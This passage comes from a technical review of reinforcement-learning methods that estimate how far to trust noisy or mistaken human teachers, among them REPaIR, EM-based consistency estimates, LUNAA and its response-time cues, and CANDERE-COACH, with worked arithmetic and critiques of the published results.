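Later work reuses parts of the method. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) adapted the best-return formula to action advice in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. When the wrong advice was always the same, the formula combined with a check on the teacher's consistency had no discernible advantage over a preset schedule. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* applies the choice between keeping, discarding and inverting feedback to preferences. Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2023) returned to incorrect labels in *Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback*, using predictions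 of the learning curve, which tracks how returns change over training.

What to compare a teacher with is still an open question. In the position paper *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues (2025) list among the field's unsolved problems how a robot can tell poor teaching from its own poor model of what the person wants. They also ask what kinds of ground truth a robot can realistically have, and give as examples a reward function written by an expert, which REPaIR needs, and a defined goal.

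REPaIR also needs a separate record for every combination of state and action. The bin task has 153 states, one for each combination of bin contents, and five actions, so it needs 765 records. In a continuous environment, the agent may never be in exactly the same state twice, so such records would be useless. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues suggest extending REPaIR to continuous states, and finding similarities between states so that the agent can predict errors where it has no record yet.

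Separate records help when a teacher is wrong in only a few states, because distrust in those states does not spread to the others. But when the same fault affects all of a teacher's labels, the agent has to discover it again for each action. If a teacher has mixed up the two buttons, detecting the reversal in 50 states does not change the agent's trust in a label it receives in a new state. This may be why REPaIR showed no advantage over plain Q-learning with a teacher who was always wrong. An agent that estimated a single consistency for the whole teacher could apply what it learned from those 50 states to every other label.

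## Estimating a teacher's error rate as a hidden variable

Yamagata and colleagues keep one such estimate, Ĉ, for each teacher and revise it during training. But counting a teacher's mistakes requires the right answers, which the agent is still learning. The method therefore treats the right answer as a *hidden variable*, which the agent cannot observe but can assign a probability to.

Erskine and colleagues trace this approach to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 estimated several observers' error rates and the true answers at the same time. Dawid and Skene used *expectation-maximization* (EM), which starts with a guess at the error rates, calculates how likely each answer is under that guess, uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats.

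### From the agent's policy to an estimate of C

Here the hidden variable is whether action a is the best one in state s. Suppose the teacher has labelled this action "right" h⁺ times and "wrong" h⁻ times. The first step, the *E-step*, calculates the probability P that the action is best. It starts from π_R, the probability that the agent's own reward-based policy gives the action, and adjusts it for the labels. If no other action in that state has labels, the result is

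$$P = \frac{\pi_R(s,a)\,\hat C^{\Delta}}{\pi_R(s,a)\,\hat C^{\Delta} + (1-\pi_R(s,a))\,(1-\hat C)^{\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = h^+ - h^-$$

The second step, the *M-step*, calculates what share of the labels is probably correct. If the action is the best one, the "right" labels are correct, and otherwise the "wrong" labels are:

$$\hat C_{s,a} = \frac{P\,h^+ + (1-P)\,h^-}{h^+ + h^-}$$

The agent puts this value back into the E-step and continues until it stops changing. The first guess is always 0.5.

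Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.9 that the action is right, and the teacher has labelled it "right" eight times and "wrong" twice. When Ĉ is 0.5, the labels carry no information, so P stays at 0.9 and the M-step raises Ĉ to 0.74. On the next pass, the labels support the agent's prior belief, so P rises to almost 1 and Ĉ moves to about 0.8, the share of "right" labels.

That is an estimate for one action in one state. To get a single value for the teacher, the agent averages over the states and actions it actually experiences:

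$$\hat C \leftarrow \hat C + \alpha\,(\hat C_{s,a} - \hat C), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{s,a}}{\lambda_{s,a} + \lambda}$$

Here λ_{s,a} is the *precision weight* of the new estimate, and λ is the weight the agent has accumulated so far. After each update, the accumulated weight becomes λ_{s,a} + 0.98λ. Without the decay factor of 0.98, α would shrink towards zero and Ĉ would eventually stop changing.

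Yamagata and colleagues chose this α because it minimises the expected squared error if the errors in the old average and the new estimate are independent. The errors are not fully independent, because an agent that returns to a state before the teacher has added labels there counts the same labels again, and because every estimate relies on the same Q-values.

### How a good teacher can look inverted

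In the example above, π_R already favoured the correct answer. Now suppose there are four actions and π_R is 0.25 for each. A perfect teacher has labelled the best action "right" ten times. The first E-step gives P = 0.25, and the M-step gives Ĉ = 0.25. At that value, a "right" label counts as evidence against an action, so P drops below 0.001 on the second pass. Ĉ then goes to zero, which means the agent treats the teacher as always wrong.

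| π_R for the action | Labels on it | Ĉ after one pass | Ĉ in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 "right", 2 "wrong" | 0.74 | about 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 8 "right", 2 "wrong" | 0.35 | about 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 10 "right" | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 10 "wrong" | 0.75 | 1 |

(These figures, and the other worked examples in this section, are arithmetic from the published formulas. The papers do not report them.)

Two explanations fit the labels equally well. Either the action is good and the teacher is reliable, or the action is bad and the teacher is consistently wrong. The estimate of the teacher's reliability therefore depends on the agent's own policy, π_R. When all the labels on an action are "right", the estimate goes to 1 if π_R is above 0.5 and to 0 if it is below, regardless of the number of labels. If π_R is below 0.5, a single "right" label is enough to start moving the estimate towards 0.

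This is circular. The agent needs a teacher because it does not know which action is best, but it uses its own estimates of how good the actions are to decide whether to trust the teacher.

The last row of the table shows that criticism has the opposite effect. An agent with no prior knowledge gives any particular action less than a 50% chance of being the best, so a label of "wrong" raises its estimate of the teacher's accuracy. If a perfect teacher comments on random actions and each state has labels on only one of them, about a quarter of the estimates go to 0 and three quarters go to 1. The average is 0.75, which is below the true value of 1 but still above 0.5. If a perfect teacher only praises, as many of Loftin and colleagues' volunteers nearly did, the average is 0.

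The problem is milder with only two actions. An agent that has learned nothing has a π_R of 0.5, so Ĉ stays at 0.5 and the agent ignores the teacher's labels instead of inverting them.

### The size of Q-values as a measure of knowledge

The precision weight limits this damage. It multiplies the number of labels in a state by the size of the agent's Q-values there:

$$\lambda_{s,a} = \Big(\sum_{a'} |Q(s,a')|\Big) \times (\text{labels in state } s)$$

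The Q-values start at zero, so large ones suggest that the agent has learned something. In Pac-Man, winning adds 500 points and each step subtracts 1. With ten labels each, an early state with four Q-values of −1 would have a weight of 40, and a state close to winning with four Q-values around 400 would have a weight of about 16,000.

Suppose the agent has visited many early states and the estimate was 0 in each. With the decay factor, their accumulated weight levels off at 50 × 40 = 2,000. A single visit to the state close to winning then has an α of 16,000/18,000, or 0.89. If the estimate there is 1, Ĉ jumps from 0 to 0.89.

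The weight does not always prevent the early mistake, though. Yamagata and colleagues allow λ to start at zero or at a small positive number. If it starts at zero, α is 1 for the first estimate with nonzero weight, and that estimate completely replaces the initial 0.5. Starting λ well above the early weights is safer because it keeps Ĉ near 0.5, but the agent then ignores the teacher until it has learned something itself.

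Large Q-values can also be wrong. Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge that their weight works only if the Q-values start at or near zero, and they leave finding a better weight to future work. If a designer starts all four Q-values in a state at 500 to encourage exploration, ten labels give that state a weight of 20,000 before the agent has learned anything. The agent then gives full weight to an estimate that mistakes a teacher who praises good actions for one whose feedback is reversed.

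The agent can also be confidently wrong in some states. The experiments used a temperature τ of 1.5, which is very low for rewards of this size. If the agent values a mediocre action at 410 and the three others, including the best one, at 400, it gives the mediocre action a π_R of 0.996. If a good teacher then labels that action "wrong" ten times, the estimate for it goes to 0, with a weight of 16,100.

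One such state does not lower the average much. If the teacher objects to the first step of a ten-step route but approves of the other nine, and the weights are equal, Ĉ is about 0.9. The estimate falls below 0.5 only if the agent is wrong in states that together hold most of the weight.

The policy is also more certain than the agent's experience justifies. With a learning rate of 0.05, one loss of 500 points lowers an action's Q-value from 0 to −25. If the other three actions still have Q-values of 0, the action's π_R falls to about one in 50 million. With Griffith and colleagues' Bayesian Q-learning, one loss would not be enough to practically rule out the action.

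### Eight teachers in Pac-Man

The main test of the method was the Pac-Man game with eight simulated teachers, whose true C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The agent multiplied the teachers' label-based policies together, using a separate Ĉ for each.

All eight estimates converged towards the true values. Yamagata and colleagues report that the agent beat one that assumed C was 0.8 for every teacher, and learned almost as fast as one that knew each teacher's C. The published estimates are averages over 200 runs, so they could hide an occasional run in which a teacher's estimate ended up on the wrong side of 0.5.

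If the agent knows C, a label moves the log-odds in the right direction by an average of (2C − 1) ln(C/(1 − C)). This average is 0.83 whether C is 0.2 or 0.8, which is why teachers with those two values were about equally useful once the agent had estimated their C.

If the eight values were 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9, and an agent knew them, one label from each teacher would together add 4.26 on average to its log-odds for the right answer. An agent that assumed 0.8 for every teacher would gain only 1.11 from the same eight labels. The best teacher provides about 41% of the larger total, and the three teachers who are usually wrong provide 29%.

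The agent found the right values despite the circularity, probably because the game suited the method. Q-values started near zero, and the teachers' policy came from Q-learning on the same game with the same rewards. As the agent learned, its policy moved closer to the teachers' policy and became a better standard for judging these teachers' feedback. If a person had approved of several good strategies or had a different goal in mind, the agent's policy would not have come to match their judgments in the same way.

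An earlier version of the method used real sensors as teachers. Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback*, trained an agent on recorded data from a wrist-worn device. Every five seconds, the agent chose whether to identify the wearer's activity from low-power measurements or from more informative ones that used more battery power. One teacher classified the activity using passive infrared sensors, and the other used depth cameras. Each teacher's feedback depended on whether its classification matched the one from the low-power or the higher-power measurements.

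The agent with teachers learned faster than ordinary Q-learning and reached a higher reward. Its estimates of both teachers' consistency rose during training, which the researchers attribute to the feedback agreeing with what the agent had learned. Nothing in the setup made the sensors more accurate over time. Part of the rise is Ĉ moving away from its starting value of 0.5, but the rest would fit an agent that was getting better at judging whether feedback was correct.

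The final estimate was slightly higher for the cameras than for the infrared sensors, as the researchers expected. They point out that a designer would have had trouble setting these values in advance. They had no independent measure of the teachers' accuracy, so they could not check whether the estimates were right.

### Starting from the assumption that teachers are mostly right

Erskine and colleagues, from the same research group, changed the estimation method in 2025. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over each teacher's C instead of a single number, and updates it with *variational inference*, which, like EM, alternates between estimating the teachers' reliability and estimating the best actions. The distribution starts as Beta(90, 10), as if the agent had already graded 100 labels from each teacher and found 90 correct.

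This reverses the outcome of the example with four actions and ten "right" labels. The agent still begins with a π_R of 0.25, so on the first pass it counts 2.5 of the labels as correct and 7.5 as mistakes. But with the 100 imaginary labels added, the mean estimate of C only falls from 0.9 to 0.84. At 0.84, ten "right" labels are overwhelming evidence that the action is best, so on the second pass the agent counts all ten as correct and the mean rises to 0.91.

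The agent would reach the same 0.91 if an inverted teacher gave ten "right" labels to a bad action. The starting assumption makes the agent trust either teacher until the rewards provide evidence against the labels, and does not help it tell them apart. With a teacher whose true C is 0.2, the mean would fall below 0.5 only after about 134 labels, even if the agent graded every one correctly. The assumption is a more sensible starting point than an uninformed policy because most people's labels are right more often than not.

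The new method also adds up correct and incorrect labels over all states and actions before estimating C, which helps even without the starting assumption. Suppose a perfect teacher labels each of four actions once, so the best gets "right" and the other three get "wrong". An inverted teacher would give one "wrong" and three "right" labels. The agent can use this difference because it assumes that each state has only one best action. With a flat policy and a first guess of 0.5, the estimate of C from all four labels together rises to 0.625, then 0.74, then 0.87, and continues towards 1. The 2021 method estimates C separately for each action, and its estimate for the best action still goes to zero.

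In Pac-Man, Erskine and colleagues compared agents that estimated C with agents that assumed it was 0.8. The true value was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The estimating agents did well at all four values, while the agents that assumed 0.8 did poorly when the true value was lower. The best result came from an agent that correctly assumed 0.8, so when a designer already knows the teacher's quality, estimating it gives worse results than using the known value.

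They also tested the method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where an agent chose insulin doses for three virtual patients. Five simulated teachers, with C between 0.3 and 0.9, gave feedback on about 10% of actions. When the agent picked at random which actions to ask about, the virtual adult's blood glucose was in the target range 80.4% of the time during training, compared with 60.6% without teachers. When it asked about the actions it was least certain of, the figure was 88.6%. The test did not include an agent with fixed trust, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from estimating C.

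### Checking advice against learned values

Other methods compare the teacher with the agent's Q-values more directly. Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, trained an agent to find an object in mazes in a copy of Minecraft. A neural network estimated Q-values from the screen image, so the agent could not keep a separate record for each state. A simulated teacher gave action advice, and a component called the *arbiter* decided whether to follow it.

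The arbiter first decides whether to explore at random. If not, a *confidence check* and a *consensus check* each pass with some probability. The agent follows the advice only if both pass, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value.

The confidence check depends on the network's *loss* l, a measure of its prediction error, compared with the highest loss so far:

$$p_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(l/l_{\max})}$$

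This probability is 1 when the loss is at its highest, 0.46 when the loss has fallen to a tenth of that, and 0.30 at a hundredth, so the agent relies on the teacher less as its own predictions improve. But a low loss, like a large Q-value, does not prove that the agent is right, because a network can accurately predict the results of a poor policy.

The consensus check is a form of learned trust. Its probability is multiplied by 1.004 when the advice matches the network's choice and by 0.998 when it does not, and a further adjustment of 0.1% moves it towards 0.5. (After a match, the published formula takes the larger of this probability and 1, but presumably should take the smaller.) Because of the further adjustment, a probability above 0.5 rises only if the advice and the network's choice agree more than about half the time, while one below 0.5 falls only if they agree less than about 17%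 of the time.

With four actions, an untrained network that picks at random will agree with a perfect teacher 25% of the time, so the agent's estimate of the probability that the teacher is right stays near 0.5. The agent trusts this teacher too little, but it keeps using the advice and never inverts it. Because it never inverts advice, it also cannot learn anything from a teacher who is reliably wrong.

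Lin and colleagues also had the agent act entirely at random for the first 600 episodes, so that the network had some experience before the arbiter used it to judge a teacher. The agent got no benefit from the teacher during those episodes.

With a perfect teacher, the agent learned faster than the network alone on the harder of two mazes, but advice made no difference on the easy one. When the teacher was only 50% accurate, which in this setup meant random advice, the agent did about as well as the network alone. Lin and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to inaccurate teachers.

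The evidence for the consensus check is weak. It slightly slowed learning with a perfect teacher, and as the teacher's accuracy fell, it seemed to cancel the benefit of the advice. Lin and colleagues call its value unclear, partly because a few runs that timed out strongly affected the averages. The agent made better use of good advice with the confidence check, but that check measures only the agent's own progress, so the agent would trust a good and a bad teacher equally.

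An agent can also judge each piece of advice on its own, without tracking how far to trust the adviser. *Peer Learning* (2023) compares the two approaches in a group of agents that learn together and recommend actions to one another. In one, the agent evaluates the recommended action with its own Q-function and ignores who sent it. In the other, it keeps a trust value for each peer, with a separate learning rate. It can base that value on the advantage of following the advice, which is how much better the recommended action is than the one it would have taken alone. Under that rule, an adviser who repeats what the agent already knows earns no extra trust, whereas in Lin and colleagues' consensus check such an adviser would earn the most.

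*AC-Teach* (2019) also evaluates each action, but accounts for the agent's uncertainty about how good the action is. The agent's *critic*, the part that estimates the value of actions, gives each action a range of possible values. To choose between its own action and those suggested by several teachers, the agent draws one value from each action's range and takes the action with the highest draw. When the ranges are wide, a teacher whose advice looks poor can still be chosen, which lets the agent find out whether it misjudged that teacher. The agent then stays with the same teacher until it is confident that switching would improve its return.

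In *TIRL*, Rutard, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) combine an actor-critic agent, in which one part chooses actions and another evaluates them, with a model of the human and a separate trust model. The system learns from rewards and from several kinds of occasional teaching signals by non-experts. They tested it in four setups in a maze with different simulated teachers and report that the trust model helped. As in Lin and colleagues' experiments, no person did any teaching.

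### Teachers whose quality changes

Yamagata and colleagues kept each simulated teacher's C constant, so in theory the decay factor should be 1, which counts all evidence equally. They note, however, that a value below 1 makes sense if a teacher's consistency changes or the precision weights are imperfect.

Suppose a teacher with a C of 0.9 suddenly mixes up the buttons most of the time, so that C drops to 0.2. If each update brings in one newly graded label and all the weights are equal, the speed of the agent's reaction depends on how it averages:

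| Averaging method | Updates until Ĉ falls below 0.5 | Typical random error in Ĉ at a steady C of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, after 1,000 earlier updates | about 1,330 | 0.01 |
| Decay factor of 0.98 | 43 | 0.04 |
| Constant α of 1/16 | 14 | 0.07 |

The last row uses the base rate from the 2019 wearable study, which Yamagata and colleagues chose as a compromise between learning quickly and suppressing noise. An error of 0.07 hardly matters for a teacher whose accuracy is 0.8. If the accuracy is 0.55, the same error could take Ĉ below 0.5 and make the agent invert labels that are slightly better than guesses, although labels have little influence either way when Ĉ is this close to 0.5.

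In practice, the agent would react more slowly than the table suggests, because the decay factor applies to the average over states but not to the label counts within each state. If the teacher has given a good action 18 "right" and 2 "wrong" labels, the two counts would become equal only after about 27 more labels at the new C of 0.2. With feedback on 20% of actions, the agent would have to take that action in that state about 130 more times to get those labels. Until then, each visit produces an estimate above 0.5, which the agent averages in as if it were current.

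The old labels also stay in the teacher's label-based policy, so when Ĉ finally drops below 0.5, the agent inverts all of that teacher's labels, including the 18 correct ones from before the change. To avoid this, the agent would have to let labels expire or record the estimate of C at the time each one arrived.

Erskine and colleagues' version has no decay factor. If a teacher's C fell from 0.9 to 0.2 after 1,000 labels, the agent would need about 1,470 more labels before its mean estimate of C dropped below 0.5, even if it graded all the new labels correctly. This counts the 100 imaginary labels as well as the 1,000 real ones.

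## Trust that varies from state to state, and signs of a teacher's uncertainty

A single Ĉ can hide a teacher who is right almost everywhere and always wrong in one place.

Suppose a robot has to make ten correct moves in a row, each in a different state, and one wrong move ends the attempt. Each state offers four actions. A teacher gives the right advice in nine of the states and the same wrong advice in the tenth, so her advice is right 90% of the time. The robot has not learned anything yet, so whenever it doesn't follow her, it picks an action at random. If it follows her 90% of the time in every state, it completes about 1.2% of its attempts. No other single trust value raises this above 1.3%, because with lower trust the robot makes fewer correct moves in the nine states, and with higher trust it follows the bad advice more often in the tenth. A robot that trusted her completely in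 nine states and not at all in the tenth would succeed 25% of the time.

REPaIR already bases its trust in feedback on the returns for each state and action. Scherf and colleagues built a similar method for action advice, LUNAA (learning from unreliable action advice), which also uses two other signs that advice may be wrong.

### Three signs of bad advice

LUNAA calculates three numbers between 0 and 1 for each state s and advised action a_h. The first is *consistency*, which measures how often the teacher has repeated the advice in that state:

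$$c = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{N_{a_h}/N - 0.5}{0.5}\right)$$

Here N is the number of pieces of advice stored for the state (at most the last ten), and N_{a_h} is how many of them recommended a_h. With ten stored, c is 1 if all of them recommended a_h, 0.6 if eight did, and 0 if half or fewer did.

The second number is *retrospective optimality*, o, which is REPaIR's rescaled best return applied to advice.

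The third, b, comes from *behavioural cues*. People often take longer to answer when they are unsure, so LUNAA turns the response time RT into a certainty score:

$$rt = 1 - \frac{RT - RT_{min}}{RT_{max} - RT_{min}}$$

The agent keeps the score between 0 and 1. It calculates a second score from how much the teacher's facial muscles move while they decide, and combines the two scores. Unlike the other two signs, b is informative from the first piece of advice.

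Trust in the advice is the lowest of the three numbers:

$$t_h = \min(c,\ o,\ b)$$

Advice with a c of 1, an o of 0.95 and a b of 0.1 therefore gets a trust of 0.1. The rule is cautious, but it makes false alarms more common. If each of the three signs wrongly cast doubt on 10% of good advice, independently of the others, the agent would doubt 27% of it.

LUNAA then sets this trust against the agent's *self-confidence*, t_q. This number rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 during training and is the same in every state. The designer chooses when it starts to rise and how fast. The agent follows the advice with probability

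$$P(\text{follow}) = \min(t_h,\ 1 - t_q)$$

(This is the rule in the paper's pseudocode. One of the paper's equations has the probabilities the other way round, which would make the agent follow advice more often the less it trusted it.)

When the teacher is silent, the agent applies the same rule to the action the teacher has recommended most often in that state. When the agent does not follow advice, it uses ordinary Q-learning with some random exploration.

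Scherf and colleagues compared LUNAA with a baseline that uses only the self-confidence schedule and follows advice with probability 1 − t_q in every state. In this report's terms, the baseline uses fixed trust, and LUNAA adds learned trust.

### One bad cell in a gridworld

The first test used a grid of 20 cells. The agent earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for entering the fire, and lost one for every other step. An episode lasted at most 15 steps. A simulated teacher gave advice during the first 20 episodes. The advice was right everywhere except in one cell, where the teacher either picked one of the three wrong moves at random or always said "up". Scherf and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times.

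When the wrong advice was random, an agent that used the advice without any measure of trust failed to learn the task. Even without behavioural cues, LUNAA learned significantly faster than both the baseline and an agent with no teacher. This may be because its consistency formula usually gives random advice a score of 0. Once the agent has stored ten random choices among three moves, the latest move has only about a 14% chance of making up more than half of them, which it must do to score above 0.

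When the teacher always said "up", LUNAA without cues had no detectable advantage over the baseline (p = 0.605). Both learned significantly more slowly than an agent with no teacher, so the harm from one repeated mistake outweighed the benefit of correct advice in all the other cells.

The formula can also explain this. Advice that never changes has a consistency of 1. If the returns don't reveal the mistake either, t_h is close to 1 and the agent follows the advice with probability 1 − t_q, which is the baseline's rule.

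Such a mistake is easy to miss from returns, because LUNAA, like REPaIR, barely distinguishes a short detour from a direct route. The pseudocode may add to the problem, because it records the teacher's advice before the agent decides whether to reject it, and later credits the return to everything recorded. An agent that rejected "up" and reached the goal with its own move would count that success as evidence for "up". Scherf and colleagues do not discuss this, and the program they ran may have differed from the pseudocode.

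Adding simulated behavioural cues fixed the failure. Advice the teacher was certain about scored between 0.8 and 1, and advice it was uncertain about, which here meant wrong advice, scored between 0 and 0.2, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. LUNAA then learned significantly faster than the baseline, LUNAA without cues, and the agent with no teacher. It was also less sensitive than the baseline to the self-confidence settings, and beat the agent with no teacher at every setting tested.

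The result depended on which kind of error the cues made. LUNAA still learned faster than an agent with no teacher when half of the correct advice looked uncertain, but it learned more slowly when half of the wrong advice looked certain. An agent that rejects good advice has to work out the move for itself, which takes time but does no lasting harm, whereas one that keeps accepting the same bad advice has fewer chances to find the right move.

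### Sorting objects with 28 people

Scherf and colleagues then asked 28 people to advise a robot arm that sorted objects into boxes. The robot had to sort by weight, which it could sense only after lifting an object and which the people couldn't sense at all. The participants used a tablet to choose the robot's next action, such as going to an object, grasping it or moving to a particular box.

In the first two parts of the study, the objects were blue or orange and the boxes had matching coloured labels. Nobody told the participants the sorting rule, so they were likely to assume it was colour. Their advice about the order of the steps, such as going to an object before grasping it, was mostly useful, but their advice about which box to use was wrong much more often. They received no information about the results in the first part, but in the second they found out after each episode whether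 the robot had sorted the object correctly.

The comparison of learning speed used 50 simulated experiments, in which the agent received recordings of this advice for eight episodes and then continued without a teacher. LUNAA, again without behavioural cues, learned significantly faster than the baseline, with a median of 4.6 against 5.3 (the paper gives no unit, but these are probably episodes). It also learned faster than an agent with no advice. Because the advice was recorded, participants could not respond to the agent's behaviour. A person who saw the robot ignoring their advice might have changed the advice or stopped giving any.

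This is compatible with the gridworld result, even though a person who sorts by colour is making a consistent mistake, because the robot's description of the state included only the weight on its arm and the position of its gripper. If some heavy objects were blue and others orange, a person who always sorted by colour would recommend different boxes in states that looked identical to the agent, which the consistency check can detect. If the state description had included colour, the same advice would have looked consistent. The study therefore probably tested the easier of the two cases from the gridworld.

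The researchers analysed behavioural cues separately, so the cues played no part in the comparison of learning speed. In the first part, participants were more often wrong about boxes, yet they gave that advice slightly faster than other advice (a median of 1.60 seconds, compared with 1.81). A trust score that treated faster responses as more reliable would therefore have favoured the less accurate advice. In the second part, where participants could see the results, they took longer to choose a box than to give other advice.

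In the third part, the participants knew that weight mattered and helped the robot sort containers into boxes for light, medium and heavy objects. They had practised with containers full of feathers or stones, but some later containers held screws or a mixture. The researchers had set the weight limits so that first guesses about these later containers could be wrong.

| Type of advice | Median response time |
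|---|---|
| Which box, familiar object | 1.17 s |
| Other steps | 1.27 s |
| Which box, unfamiliar object | 2.56 s |

People clearly hesitated over unfamiliar objects, but the certainty score changed much less than the response time. Its median fell from 1.0 for familiar objects to 0.83 for unfamiliar ones. The score reaches 0 only at the slowest response that any participant gave, so taking twice as long as usual hardly lowers it. At a score of 0.83, LUNAA would still follow the advice up to 83% of the time if nothing else lowered its trust. The simulated cues that fixed the gridworld failure had given wrong advice a score of at most 0.2, apart from the 5% of errors. The robot could reject advice in this part of the study, but Scherf and colleagues report no learning results for it.

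Facial movement was less useful. The researchers left out seven participants with beards because the software could not track their faces well. The others moved their faces slightly more when advising on unfamiliar objects, but the resulting score did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice.

### Detecting uncertainty

In *Are You Sure?*, Scherf, Gasche and colleagues (2024) built a more elaborate detector. They recorded 27 people deciding which of two fruits was heavier, or which of two images, shown for one second, contained more dots. After each answer, the participants rated how certain they were. The researchers trained a classifier to predict these ratings from response time, speech, gaze, head movement and facial expression, and always tested it on a person left out of the training data. Ten annotators also judged the participants' certainty from the recordings, without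 hearing the questions.

| Basis for the judgement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All cues combined | 0.725 |
| Response time alone | 0.713 |
| Human annotators | 0.696 |
| Speech alone | 0.625 |
| Gaze alone | 0.612 |
| Head movement alone | 0.603 |
| Facial expression alone | 0.563 |

The combined classifier was significantly more accurate than the annotators, but not significantly more accurate than response time alone. On these tasks, a robot that measured only response time would have done almost as well as one that also used a camera and a microphone.

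Accuracy varied widely between people. For one participant, the classifier was 89% accurate using response time alone and 47% accurate using facial expression alone. For another, the figures were 63% and 82%. The researchers suggest calibrating the classifier to each person. They had already done this to some extent by scaling each measurement to the person's range over a whole set of questions. A robot working with a new teacher would not yet have the data to calculate that range.

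Participants felt less observed when a robot asked the questions than when a person did, and they seem to have smiled less. The classifier's accuracy did not differ significantly between the robot and human questioners.

The classifier predicts whether people *feel* uncertain, which is not the same as whether they are wrong. Its published scores suggest that it misses about 32% of the answers people called uncertain and raises a false alarm for about 23% of those they called certain. Suppose a teacher gives half of their wrong advice confidently. The classifier would then flag about 68% of the hesitant mistakes but only 23% of the confident ones, and 54% of all wrong advice would pass as certain. In the gridworld, LUNAA was already worse off than an agent with no teacher at 50%. (The comparison is rough, since LUNAA uses a graded score and averages it over repeated advice.)

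So cues can expose a teacher who is guessing, but they do little to identify one who has misunderstood the task. If the misunderstanding also adds only a few extra steps, all three of LUNAA's signs will be close to 1. The sorting study suggests that letting teachers see the results helps. People who could see when the robot had put an object in the wrong box began to hesitate, which the robot could detect.

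The same research group had earlier tried to use people's facial reactions to an agent's behaviour as a reward. Koert, Kempf and colleagues (2025) describe this attempt in *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis des vom BMFTR geförderten Vorhabens*, the final report of the German project that produced LUNAA. The reactions correlated slightly with how well the agent was doing, but the researchers could not build a stable learning system on them. They attributed this to the complexity of facial behaviour and to an experiment that did not engage people enough to produce consistent expressions. They then turned to detecting uncertainty.

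### Trust in the agent's own policy

Whether an agent should reject advice also depends on what it would do instead. Under LUNAA's exploration rule, for example, an agent relying on its own policy acts at random with probability 1/√v in a state it has visited v times. It therefore always acts at random on the first visit, but only 10% of the time after 100 visits.

Suppose only one of four actions is right in each state. Advice that is right 40% of the time is worth following on the agent's first visit to a state, because a random choice is right only 25% of the time. After 100 visits, the agent can probably do better by itself. But LUNAA's self-confidence depends only on the number of episodes, so at any given point in training it is the same for a new state as for one the agent has visited 100 times.

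*Learning from Imperfect Human Input in Interactive Machine Learning* (Kempf, 2025) presents a successor, LUNAA-TIP, which also varies the agent's trust in its own policy from state to state. (Kempf published the earlier papers under the name Scherf.) This trust can be based, for example, on how many times the agent has visited a state. LUNAA-TIP also runs the uncertainty classifier in real time, so the robot can use it while a person is giving advice. The group's full account of the method is *Can I Trust You?*, an article by Kempf, Maurer and colleagues for *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction*.

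Koert and colleagues built five measures of the policy's uncertainty into LUNAA and compared them. In gridworlds with simulated advice, LUNAA-TIP learned faster than LUNAA, which learned faster than the state-independent baseline. They also ran a robot experiment in which 26 participants gave advice based on ambiguous observations, and some of that advice was wrong. The uncertainty classifier helped identify unreliable advice. LUNAA-TIP also handled wrong advice better than a version whose trust in its own policy was the same in every state.

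Koert and colleagues give no effect sizes for these comparisons and do not say which of the five measures worked best. This makes it hard to judge from their summary how much of the improvement came from the classifier and how much from the new measure of self-confidence.

In principle, state-dependent self-confidence offers some protection against a confidently mistaken teacher, because the agent does not have to detect the mistake in the teacher's behaviour. Once it has learned a state well, it can ignore the advice there and still accept it elsewhere. But the number of visits to a state can be a poor measure of how much the agent has learned about it. If the agent followed the same wrong advice on 95 of 100 visits, it had only five chances to try anything else. It could detect this gap by counting how often it has tried each action, or by tracking its uncertainty about each action's value,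 as in Bayesian Q-learning.

### Dividing the advice among states

An agent needs more evidence to estimate trust separately for each state than to estimate a single value. Suppose a teacher who is right 80% of the time has given 200 pieces of advice, and the agent can tell which were correct. If the agent pools all the advice, its estimate of the teacher's accuracy will typically be off by about 0.03. If it divides the advice evenly among 20 states, it has ten pieces for each, and the typical error grows to 0.13. With 200 states, it has one piece per state, so each estimate is either 0 or 1.

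The tests of LUNAA avoided this problem by using small tasks. The gridworld had 20 cells, and 20 episodes of up to 15 steps could provide as many as 300 pieces of advice. The first two parts of the sorting study had only 12 states. In a larger task, many states would have only one piece of advice. With no other advice to contradict it, its consistency is always 1, so the consistency check would give the highest trust to advice in the states where the agent has the least evidence.

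With more advice per state, the check has a different weakness. It lowers trust because of random slips, which would have cancelled out anyway, and keeps trust high when the teacher repeats a mistake. If a teacher makes random slips and eight of ten suggestions in a state agree, consistency is 0.6. When the teacher is silent, the agent will then follow the majority suggestion at most 60% of the time, even though the majority is almost certainly correct if the teacher is right 80% of the time. If the teacher makes the same mistake all ten times, consistency is 1.

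It also penalises a teacher who knows more than one good route. If moving right and moving down are equally good and she recommends each one half the time, both actions have a consistency of 0.

One possible compromise is to start every state at the teacher's overall average and adjust it with evidence from that state. Suppose the average is 0.9 and the agent gives it the weight of ten pieces of advice. After ten wrong suggestions in one state, trust there falls to 0.45, while a state with no evidence stays at 0.9. If the average had less weight, the agent would detect the bad state sooner, but a few random mistakes would make it distrust good advice.

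## Judging teachers without a reward function

LUNAA and REPaIR can compare a teacher's input with returns. An agent that learns only from people has no returns to use, so its designer has to make assumptions about the teachers. Some designers assume they know how often a teacher makes mistakes. Others assume more teachers are right than wrong, and treat agreement among them as a sign of reliability.

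### Filtering labels at a known error rate

Deep COACH, a version of COACH in which a neural network chooses the actions, also gives every label full weight. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) adds a filter that discards or reverses suspicious labels before the agent learns from them.

The filter is a second neural network, a classifier that predicts whether the correct label for an action is "right" or "wrong". The researchers first train it on a small set of labels that they know to be correct. The agent then stores the teacher's labels and repeatedly takes a batch of them through four steps:

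1. The classifier calculates a loss for each label, which is high when the label contradicts its prediction.
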